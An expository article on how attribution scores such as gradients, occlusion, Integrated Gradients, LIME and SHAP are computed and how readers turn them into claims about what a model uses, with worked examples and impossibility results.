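# From attribution scores to claims about what a model uses

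## What is an attribution score, and how does it become a claim about importance?

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining the output of a machine learning model. Given one input, such as a sentence or an image, an attribution method gives each part of it (each word or pixel) a score, which is a number meant to express that part's share in the output. People usually see scores as shades of colour laid over the text or image, and they read the colours as statements such as "this word was important" or "the model relies on that region". A claim is a statement of this kind, in ordinary language, about what a model uses or how it behaves. The interpretation step is the move from score to claim.

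Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) give a typical case in *EXSUM*. The input is a film review that calls the plot shaky but the script "still memorable for some great one-liners". The model is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, further trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, and it correctly labels this one positive. SHAP, a popular attribution method, gives "memorable" a score of 0.48, "great" 0.37, "for" -0.02, "one-liners" -0.14 and "shaky" -0.39. These scores cover only one sentence, but readers may infer from them that the model generally recognises strongly positive words and ignores stop words (very common words such as "for" and "the" that carry little meaning of their own), as a good sentiment classifier should. That generalisation held up badly when Zhou and colleagues checked it on other sentences.

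They separate two things that such a reader runs together. The scores are a mathematical description of the model's behaviour on one input. "The model recognises positive words" is a high-level interpretation. Between the two they draw a chain:

input → mathematical description → high-level interpretation

and they call this train of thought "(unconscious)". The first arrow is a computation, which anyone with the same model, input and settings can repeat. For the second there is no formula. That the prediction falls by 32% when someone sets the embedding of "great" to zero (the embedding is the list of numbers by which the network represents the word) is a mathematical description. That "great" was important to the model is an interpretation, and the reader supplies it.

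### Five ways to compute a score

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) lists five common attribution methods for text, each of which defines a word's contribution differently. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's output for an input $x$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The output is usually the probability of one class, or the raw number from which the model computes that probability.

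The simplest score is the gradient:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how steeply the output would rise or fall if part $i$ changed by a tiny amount and everything else stayed fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for an image classifier. They started from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a weight can be read as the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are given by the gradient. They read large gradients literally, as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. For text, each part is a whole embedding, and Zhou and Shah use the length of the gradient vector as the score, so it has no sign.

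Occlusion removes a part and records the difference:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$, and the score measures how much the output changes when only that part is removed. Researchers began using the language of importance early. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering portions of an image to reveal which are "important for classification". In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from sentences and defined a word's "importance" as the relative change in the correct label's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that label. A negative score means that the model does better without the word. "Revelatory" scored -0.90 in a negative review that began with "flat" and went on to praise one performance,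 because erasing the word made the model more likely to label the review correctly.

Integrated Gradients answers a weakness of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the weakness with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output is higher by 1 than it was at $x = 0$. Their method picks a reference input $x'$, the baseline, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

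$$s_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The score measures how much of the output's change between baseline and input comes from part $i$ as all the parts move together along that line. For the function that flattens out, the score is 1 when the baseline is 0. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

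LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the input with random words missing, runs the model on each copy $z$, and fits a linear model to the results. If $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that records which words are present in the copy, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

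where $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. A further constraint allows only a fixed number of words to have nonzero weights, so that a person can take in the result. The score of word $i$ is its weight $w_i$: the effect of the word's presence in the linear model that best imitates the real one in the neighbourhood of this input.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. With $N$ for the set of all parts and $v(S)$ for the output when only the parts in $S$ are present,

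$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output from adding part $i$ to the parts in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those parts come before $i$. So the score is the average change in output from adding part $i$, over all possible orders of adding the parts.

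Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They proved that, for a given $v$, Shapley values are the only scores of their additive type with three properties: the scores account for the whole output, missing parts get zero, and a part's score never falls if its contribution grows or stays the same in every combination. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ combinations of parts, which is too many to compute for an ordinary paragraph, so the software approximates the scores. The 0.48 for "memorable" is an average over the many ways of building up the sentence word by word, most of which pass through fragments that no reviewer would write.

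### Baselines and completeness

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the five definitions differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. The inputs are like two words that have an effect only together. The paper computes Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline. The other rows of the table follow from the formulas above, with absent parts set to 0.

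| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| LIME (with a constant term) | ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |

LIME gives scores of ½ if it weights all four on-off copies of the input equally. The scores approach 1 as it puts more of the weight on the copies nearest the original.

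Every method in the table except the gradient needs something to stand in for an absent part. The baseline provides this. It is the reference input, or set of inputs, with which the method compares the actual one. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest an all-black picture for images and an embedding of zeros for text. Other researchers delete the word or replace it with a neutral placeholder.

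SHAP typically starts from the model's average output over a set of inputs, which is the prediction one would make knowing nothing about the input being explained. Each score is a share of the difference between that average and the actual output. One can fill in absent parts from other inputs regardless of the words that remain, or only from inputs that agree with those words. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two procedures are equivalent only when the parts are statistically independent of each other, which the words of a sentence are not.

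The choice of baseline can change the scores. If the baseline in the two-input model is $(1, 0)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input. The model and its output haven't changed, and both sets of scores are correct for their own baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heat map should publish the assumptions with it.

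The last column of the table concerns completeness, the property that the scores sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Integrated Gradients has this property, apart from small approximation errors, and so do Shapley values, for which Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. Gradient and occlusion scores need not have it. In the example, they sum to 2, although the output rises by only 1. Completeness lets us describe a score as a share of the change in output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. For the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to the first number, while Shapley values split it evenly. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients,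 concede that preferring one of them seems "somewhat subjective".

### Faithful, plausible and still misread

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They imagine a system that colours random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the coloured content words more sensible, trust the answers shown with them, and make better decisions as a result, even though the colours do not show how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation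 simplifies and will be wrong somewhere.

Researchers still use these definitions for language models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts them and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

An occlusion score records exactly how the output changed when one word was removed, so there is little in it to dispute. Doubts about faithfulness begin when someone offers the score as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a heat map as already a claim about which parts of the input are more relevant than others. In their usage, some of the interpretation has therefore happened before anyone reads the map.

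A reader can draw a false claim even from an entirely faithful score. In the two-input model, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is correctly calculated as ½. A reader might conclude that the output would fall by half without $x_1$, but it would fall to 0. The mistake is in the interpretation, so a more accurate calculation would not prevent it.

Readers also interpret scores through their own expectations. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a punctuation mark with a high score, whose influence on the model a person may underestimate because punctuation would hardly sway a human judge. They stress that this is separate from faithfulness, although research on explaining language models generally relies on the unstated assumption that readers interpret scores as intended.

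*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) presents a thought experiment about highlights, which are scores with only two values, marked and unmarked. One component of a model selects some words of a text, and a second component makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers count such a highlight as faithful because the second component provably had no other input. But the first component could work out the answer itself and encode it by marking words near the beginning of the text for one class and near the end for the other. Someone who looks at the highlight will assume that the meaning of the marked words determined the prediction, when only their position did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose aligned faithfulness, which requires that the explanation accurately reflect the model's steps and that those steps fit the behaviour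 people ascribe to the model when they see the explanation. Checking the second condition requires knowing what people conclude from the scores, which no test of the scores alone can reveal.

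## What can "this word was important" mean?

When a word has a high score, people tend to conclude that it was important. Schuff and colleagues note that researchers often understand this causally: changing a high-scoring word should change the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring one. That leaves open what kind of change they mean, what the rest of the text looks like when it happens, and whether the output only has to move or the decision has to flip. "This word was important" can stand for at least six claims:

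- Removing the word would change the output.
- The decision needs the word, so the model would decide differently without it.
- The word alone is enough for the decision.
- The word pushes the output up on average over contexts.
- A small change to the word would matter.
- The word favoured this answer over a particular other answer.

Some of these can be true of a word in a given text while others are false. Most heat maps come without a definition of importance, but a few papers state which meaning they intend. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which looks for efficient ways to trace generated text back to earlier words, defines words as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates, so a reader knows what experiment would refute a claim of influence.

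### A model that reads "not good"

Suppose a sentiment model scores an empty text 0, "good" +2, "not" -0.5 and "not good" -1.5. Scores below 0 count as negative, so the model classifies "not good" as negative. How did the word "good" affect that result?

Occlusion removes each word in turn. Without "good" the text is "not", so the score of "good" is -1.5 - (-0.5) = -1.0. Without "not" the text is "good", so the score of "not" is -1.5 - 2 = -3.5. Each word lowers the output when the other is present.

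A Shapley value averages a word's effect on the output over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding "good" first raises the output from 0 to 2, a change of +2. Adding it second lowers the output from -0.5 to -1.5, a change of -1. The average is +0.5. For "not", the two changes are -0.5 and -3.5, and the average is -2.0. The two scores sum to -1.5, which is the difference between the outputs for "not good" and the empty text, as completeness requires.

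LIME fits a linear model to the four outputs. With $a = 1$ when "not" is present and $b = 1$ when "good" is present, and all four texts weighted equally, the best fit is

$$0.75 - 2.0\,a + 0.5\,b$$

so the scores are the same as the Shapley values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, explain why. Equal weighting produces the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that averages a word's effect over all combinations of the other words instead of all orders. With two words, both methods average the same two numbers; with more words they can differ. The linear model is a poor imitation here. It misses every one of the four outputs by 0.75.

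The gradient and Integrated Gradients need a model that also has outputs for values between 0 and 1. One that agrees with all four texts is

$$f(a, b) = 2b - 0.5a - 3ab$$

At $a = b = 1$ its slope is $2 - 3a = -1.0$ for "good" and $-0.5 - 3b = -3.5$ for "not", the same as occlusion. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$:

$$s_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (2 - 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5 \qquad s_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 (-0.5 - 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = -2.0$$

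These are the Shapley values again. The slope for "good" is positive for the first two thirds of the path and negative for the last third, where the input most resembles the actual text.

| What "important" might mean | How to check it | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the word changes the output | Occlusion | -3.5 | -1.0 |
| A small change to the word matters | Gradient | -3.5 | -1.0 |
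| The word shifts the output on average over contexts | Shapley values, equally weighted LIME, Integrated Gradients from zero | -2.0 | +0.5 |
| The decision needs the word | Remove it and see whether the decision flips | yes | no |
| The word is enough for the decision | Run the model on the word alone | yes | no |

The claim "'good' pushed the output towards positive" is true if it refers to an average over contexts, since the score is +0.5. It is false if it means that this text's output is higher because "good" is in it, since the output is -1.5 with "good" and would be -0.5 without it. This difference does not come from an error in any method. The "contexts" in the average are fragments of this one text, including the empty fragment, and not other sentences in which people might use the word.

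Recent papers use wording that fits either meaning. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked positions over many steps. It scores each word of the prompt along a straight path from the model's internal state with the prompt masked to its state with the prompt present. In the paper's terms, a positive score means that the word "drives the model toward its target", and a negative score means that the word's presence suppresses the target. A word can have a positive score even though deleting it raises the output, as "good" does on the path from zero, but a reader could easily take the paper's wording as a prediction about deletion.

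### Why the scores split

The split comes from the interaction term $-3ab$. Alone, "good" scores +2 and "not" scores -0.5, which add up to +1.5. The model gives -1.5 for the two together, so the interaction adds -3. Occlusion assigns the whole -3 to each word (2 - 3 = -1 for "good" and -0.5 - 3 = -3.5 for "not") and so counts it twice. Shapley values assign half of it to each. A score based on adding each word to an empty text assigns it to neither and gives +2 and -0.5. Nothing in the model determines which division is right, because the -3 arises only when both words are present.

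If $f$ were just $2b - 0.5a$, there would be no interaction to divide between the words. All five methods would give +2 to "good" and -0.5 to "not", and the claims about removal, small changes and averages would be true or false together. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove more generally that methods agree on a linear model if they use the same baseline, satisfy completeness, give zero to inputs the model ignores, and give a sum of two models the sum of their scores. For such methods on a smooth curved model, if the scores also do not jump when the model changes slightly, they prove that the scores differ from the linear ones by at most an amount that grows with the model's curvature. Language models contain many interactions, since negation, idiom and word order all depend on them.

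Covert and colleagues prove that, without the limit on the number of words, the quantity LIME computes depends on how it weights the texts. If only the full text and the texts missing one word get any weight, LIME reproduces occlusion and gives "good" a score of -1.0. If only the empty text and the single-word texts get any weight, the score is +2. Equal weights give +0.5, as above. A heat map labelled "LIME" could therefore show "good" as either positive or negative.

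Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods, applied to the same predictions, typically had rank correlations below 0.5. When such methods compute different quantities, Sarpong and Commey write, "it would be strange if they agreed". They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input in the same way, then comparing baselines and the treatment of absent parts, and then measuring the approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

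The gradient matches occlusion in the example only because $f$ is linear in each word when the other stays fixed. Where the output has flattened out, as in the one-variable function that motivated Integrated Gradients, the gradient can be zero even though removing the word would change the output. A low gradient score is therefore no evidence that the model could do without the word.

### Needed, enough, or neither

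In the example, "not" is both necessary and sufficient for the negative decision, since removing it makes the decision positive and "not" alone is already negative. "Good" is neither, since removing it leaves the decision unchanged and "good" alone gives a positive one. To test whether a word is necessary, one can subtract its occlusion score from the output and check whether the sign changes. This doesn't work with Shapley values. Subtracting the value for "good" (+0.5) from the output (-1.5) gives -2.0, but the output without "good" is -0.5. To test whether a word is sufficient, one has to run the model on that word alone. Occlusion does this here only because the text has two words; in a longer text, it removes one word and keeps the rest.

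Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, argue that an ordinary score leaves a reader unable to tell the two apart. Their example is "I hate women". A perfect detector of hate speech needs the word "women" here, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But "women" should be far from enough, or the detector would flag every mention of women. They define both properties as probabilities over texts $c$ similar to the original. If word $i$ is $a$ in the original, $a'$ is a replacement, $y$ is the original decision and $y'$ the other one, then

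$$\text{necessity} = P\bigl(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\bigr)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\bigl(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\bigr)$$

where the arrow means putting that word in position $i$. Necessity is the chance that the decision flips when the word goes, and sufficiency the chance that it flips to $y$ when the word comes in. Over the four texts of the invented model, with an absent word as the replacement, "not" has 1 for both and "good" has 0 for both. Yet "good" has a score other than zero from every method in the table.

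Balkır and colleagues tried this on six classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, using hand-written hateful sentences about women and Muslims. They replaced words using a text generator trained on harmless comments, so that the filler would not itself be hateful. Two of the classifiers had almost the same average SHAP score for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37, but sufficiency was 0.82 for one and 0.41 for the other. The classifier with the higher sufficiency wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or friendly sentences that mentioned Muslims, while the other flagged 22%. The SHAP scores alone gave no reason to expect this gap. The test was small, with only six classifiers and two groups, and the results depend on the generator's replacements, much as other scores depend on a baseline. Still, the case shows that checking whether a word is "enough" for a prediction, as well as whether it is "needed",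 can help distinguish a biased classifier from a usable one.

A group of words can also be important when no single word in it is needed. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Any one of the three adjectives could be removed without changing the decision, so each might have an occlusion score near zero even though the model depends on them as a set. In such cases, one can look for sets of words instead of ranking single words. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal on the smallest part of an input that preserves a decision and the smallest part whose removal destroys it. In the movie example, one adjective might be enough to preserve the decision, but all three might have to be removed to destroy it.

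The best method therefore depends on which meaning of importance is tested. Zhou and Shah prove that no score can beat occlusion at finding the single word whose removal flips the decision, since that is nearly how occlusion is defined. But when they removed words one after another, from the highest-ranked down, and averaged the fall in a sentiment classifier's output, LIME (0.68) and SHAP (0.61) did better than occlusion (0.51). When they instead searched for the ranking that did best on both removing and keeping the top words, the average fall was 0.74. They conclude that anyone who defines importance by such a measure might as well search for the explanation that maximises it.

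A feature with a high attribution score may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's decision. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, examined models that predict income or credit risk from tables of personal data. They treat a feature value as necessary, or a but-for cause, if changing it alone changes the decision, and as sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. They then searched for altered inputs that would reverse the decision, allowing only some features to change. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the three datasets, it was easier to reverse decisions by changing features outside the top three than by changing any one of the top three. In a separate model of hospital admissions with over 200 features,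 changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed more decisions than changing its first. These results are for tabular data, where a feature has a definite range of other values, whereas for text someone has to decide what may replace a word.

### Important for this answer rather than which other?

The invented model has two answers, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. A language model chooses its next word from tens of thousands of candidates, and a word in the prompt may favour the chosen word over only some of them. People who ask for an explanation usually have a particular alternative in mind. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) gives the example of a question about how a family will travel. A mention of meeting the family at the train station explains why a model answers "by train" and not "on foot", but a different alternative might need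 a different explanation.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, built the alternative into the score. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores tend to pick out the last word before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and does little to decide which. Contrastive attribution scores the difference between two outputs. With $q_t$ for the model's output for the word it chose and $q_f$ for the alternative, the occlusion version is

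$$s_i = \bigl[q_t(x) - q_t(x_{\setminus i})\bigr] - \bigl[q_f(x) - q_f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the outputs for "barking" and "crying" by 3 each. The ordinary score of "from" for "barking" is then 3, but its contrastive score for "barking" over "crying" is 0. In Yin and Neubig's heat maps, "dog" explains why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" explains why it wrote "barking" instead of "walking". These accounts of the same prediction can all be correct. A positive contrastive score is also ambiguous, because the word may have raised the output for "barking" or lowered both outputs, but that for "crying" by more.

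To test the method, Yin and Neubig used sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter, such as the noun that decides between "themselves" and "herself". For GPT-2 and a similar model, contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the prediction. This agreement with grammar is what one would hope for from a good model, but it isn't direct evidence of what these models used. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient-based scores (65.6% with the contrastive form), and 63.1% with occlusion scores (64.6% with the contrastive form). These gains are small, and where GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, accuracy was between 47% and 52% in every condition,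 which is about chance.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, apply the idea to mistakes that newer models make on standard benchmarks. They find the point where an answer first goes wrong and score the difference between the wrong token (a word or piece of a word) and one that would have corrected the answer. Their method works backwards through the network, dividing this difference at each layer among the parts that contributed to it. In one case, a small Qwen3 model was told not to use commas but wrote one anyway. The word "commas" in the instructions had no score against the comma, whereas in a larger Qwen3 model it clearly did.

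A suitable pair of tokens is often hard to find. Tan and colleagues required that the alternative token lead to a correct answer and that the model clearly prefer the wrong one. Only 17% to 41% of failures met both conditions, depending on the benchmark. In most of these cases from instruction-following, coding and agent tasks, the heat map alone showed a recognisable pattern, usually too little weight on a relevant word. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from its error, which supports a claim about the effect of removing them. The claim that a word got "too little weight" depends instead on a person's view of what the model should have used, and the researchers sorted the cases by hand.

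Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the twentieth power after "1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining this may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) treats the choice of output to score as part of the claim. For an arithmetic error like this one, even comparing a well-chosen pair of outputs may not trace the error to any word in the prompt.

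## Do the sign and size of a score show how the model would respond to a change?

Suppose a bank's model scores a loan application, and the attribution gives "savings" +0.3 and "age" almost 0. The applicant may conclude that more savings would raise the output and that being ten years older would not change it. Both conclusions treat a feature's attribution score as a prediction of how the output would change if the feature changed. Such a prediction failed in the "not good" example, where "good" had a positive Shapley value although removing it raised the output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem is not limited to negation. For SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods that share two of their basic properties, there are models on which such predictions are no better than guesses.

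### A model with one feature

The problem already appears with a single feature. Let the model be $f(x) = x^2$, and let the baseline be all values from -1 to 1, equally weighted. The average output over the baseline is 1/3. Since only one feature can account for the difference between the output and this average, every complete method gives it the same score:

$$s(x) = x^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The slope of the curve, $2x$, is the true response to a small change.

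| $x$ | Output | Score | Slope | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.8 | 0.64 | +0.31 | -1.6 | output falls |
| 0 | 0 | -0.33 | 0 | almost none |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | -0.24 | +0.6 | output rises |
| 0.577 | 0.33 | 0 | +1.15 | output rises |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | +1.8 | output rises |

At $x = 0.577$ the score is 0, but the output is rising steeply. At 0.3 the score is negative, but raising $x$ raises the output. The score is most negative at 0, the only point where a small change in $x$ has almost no effect on the output. If we pick $x$ at random from the baseline, the sign of the score matches the sign of the slope exactly half the time, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same score and opposite slopes.

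These scores are all correct. A score of -0.24 at 0.3 means that the output there is 0.24 below its average over the baseline. The score compares the output at 0.3 with the outputs at other inputs, most of them far away, and doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling at 0.3.

Reversing the sign of the score for inputs below the baseline always gives the right direction on a straight line, but not on a curve. For the line $f(x) = 2x$, with the same baseline, the score is $2x$. It is negative whenever $x$ is below 0, although raising $x$ always raises the output, so reversing the sign there corrects it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau give the general relation for the methods in their theorem on smooth models: the score is the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the curvature. On the parabola, the correction makes the sign a worse guide to direction.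 With the baseline's average, 0, as the dividing point, the corrected sign is wrong for every $x$ between -0.577 and 0.577 except 0 itself, or 58% of the range.

### The interpretation step as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting the scores as a hypothesis test, to rule out the possibility that a cleverer rule for reading them would do better. The reader wants to decide whether a claim about the model is true, such as "raising this feature a little would raise the output". The reader looks at the scores, applies a rule, and either asserts the claim or doesn't. The rule can be as complicated as the reader likes, and it can involve randomness.

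Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the reader asserts the claim on seeing scores $s$. Let $F_1$ be the set of models for which the claim is true and $F_0$ the set for which it is false. Sensitivity is how reliably the reader asserts a true claim, and specificity is how reliably the reader holds back from a false one, each for the least favourable model:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h\bigl(s(f)\bigr) \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[1 - h\bigl(s(f)\bigr)\bigr]$$

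Someone who ignores the scores and asserts the claim with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. A useful test has to bring the sum of the two above 1. Theorem 3.3 of Bilodeau and colleagues rules this out for complete and linear methods:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The proof rests on finding two models that differ in exactly the respect the reader is asking about and still receive the same scores. Consider the parabola at $x = 0.3$ next to the straight line

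$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.811x$$

Both models output 0.09 at 0.3 and average 1/3 over the baseline, so both get a score of -0.243, but the parabola is rising there and the line is falling. Any rule the reader applies to the score gives the same probability $h(-0.243)$ for both. Sensitivity is therefore at most $h(-0.243)$ and specificity at most $1 - h(-0.243)$, so they add up to at most 1. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because at 0.577 the parabola has the same output and score as a model that ignores $x$ and always outputs 1/3.

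The same construction works for any two ways the output might behave near the input. We can change one of the curves only away from the input until the two averages over the baseline agree. Completeness then ensures that the scores agree too. The argument extends to models with more features that add up a separate function of each feature, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature of such a model as though it were the only one.

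This recipe also shows what the theorem assumes. The claim must concern the model's behaviour within a limited range around the input, and the baseline must put some weight outside that range, because that is where the recipe bends the curve. The class of possible models must be rich enough to allow the bending. Functions made of a moderate number of straight pieces suffice, and ordinary neural networks can produce them. The method must be complete, and it must be linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Gradients, occlusion and LIME generally fall outside the theorem, as does Integrated Gradients in those language models where it loses completeness.

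### Reading zero as "no effect"

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 medical paper as an example of the reading they warn against. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues asked which criteria for excluding patients from cancer trials are needed. Their outcome was the hazard ratio for survival, which compares the death rate under the treatment with the rate under the alternative. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment in clinical trials* describes their tool, Trial Pathfinder, which gives each criterion a Shapley value for its effect on the hazard ratio. Liu and colleagues took values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect.

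A criterion can also have a Shapley value of zero because it raises the hazard ratio in some combinations and lowers it in others. Dropping such a criterion from one particular trial could matter a good deal. But the paper's practical conclusion has more support than this reading alone gives it. The researchers used records of patients with lung cancer to emulate trials with relaxed criteria. The pool of eligible patients more than doubled, while the hazard ratio changed by only 0.05 on average. That figure comes from applying the relaxed criteria together, so it doesn't depend on what a Shapley value of zero means.

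### How often the reading fails

Theorem 3.3 is a worst-case result. It guarantees that misleading pairs of models exist, but a trained network might rarely belong to one. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, which shows that for a simple family of models, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. The proof requires a baseline that averages zero. The result is also weak evidence about the networks people use, because the family was chosen for its mathematical properties.

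They therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten retrained networks for each, and tested two tasks. The first was recourse, which means finding which change would bring a better result for someone like the loan applicant. For this task, they used the sign of the score to predict the direction of the model's response. The second was detecting spurious features, which the model responds to but should ignore. For this task, they took a score near zero to mean that the model doesn't respond to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as guessing. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input, did better in some cases, but not consistently.

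The recourse test used the raw sign and did not account for whether the input was above or below the baseline. Correcting for this might have avoided some of its failures. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the common reading of the sign, but weaker evidence that the scores contained no useful information about direction, which the theorem establishes for the worst case.

### Small changes and simple models

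The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour at the input and so doesn't change when the curve is bent elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient gives the right answer about a small enough change, but how small depends on the model. At $x = 0.3$, the parabola's slope of 0.6 correctly indicates that lowering $x$ lowers the output, but only for steps of up to 0.3. Beyond that the output starts to climb again, and after a step of more than 0.6 it is higher than where it began. The gradient's size can also be a very poor guide to the size of the effect where the output has flattened out, as in the example that motivated Integrated Gradients. In a similar case from Sarpong and Commey, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ has a slope of 0.034 at $x = 1$, but the output falls by 0.993 if $x$ drops to 0.

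A gradient can fail to predict the effect of even a small change in the input. If the model is $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10000x)$, its output stays within 0.001 of the line $f(x) = x$, but its slope swings between -9 and 11. The gradient at any one point reflects the sine term, while increasing $x$ by 0.1 always increases the output by about 0.1.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) build a general theory from cases like this. They ask whether a score reveals anything about the model beyond the prediction itself, which is a broader question than whether it gives the right direction. They start with a class of models that the reader considers possible and keep those that make the observed prediction. Then they keep only those that would also have received the observed explanation. The explanation counts as informative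 if this second group is less flexible than the first, where flexibility is the ability to fit randomly assigned labels (Rademacher complexity).

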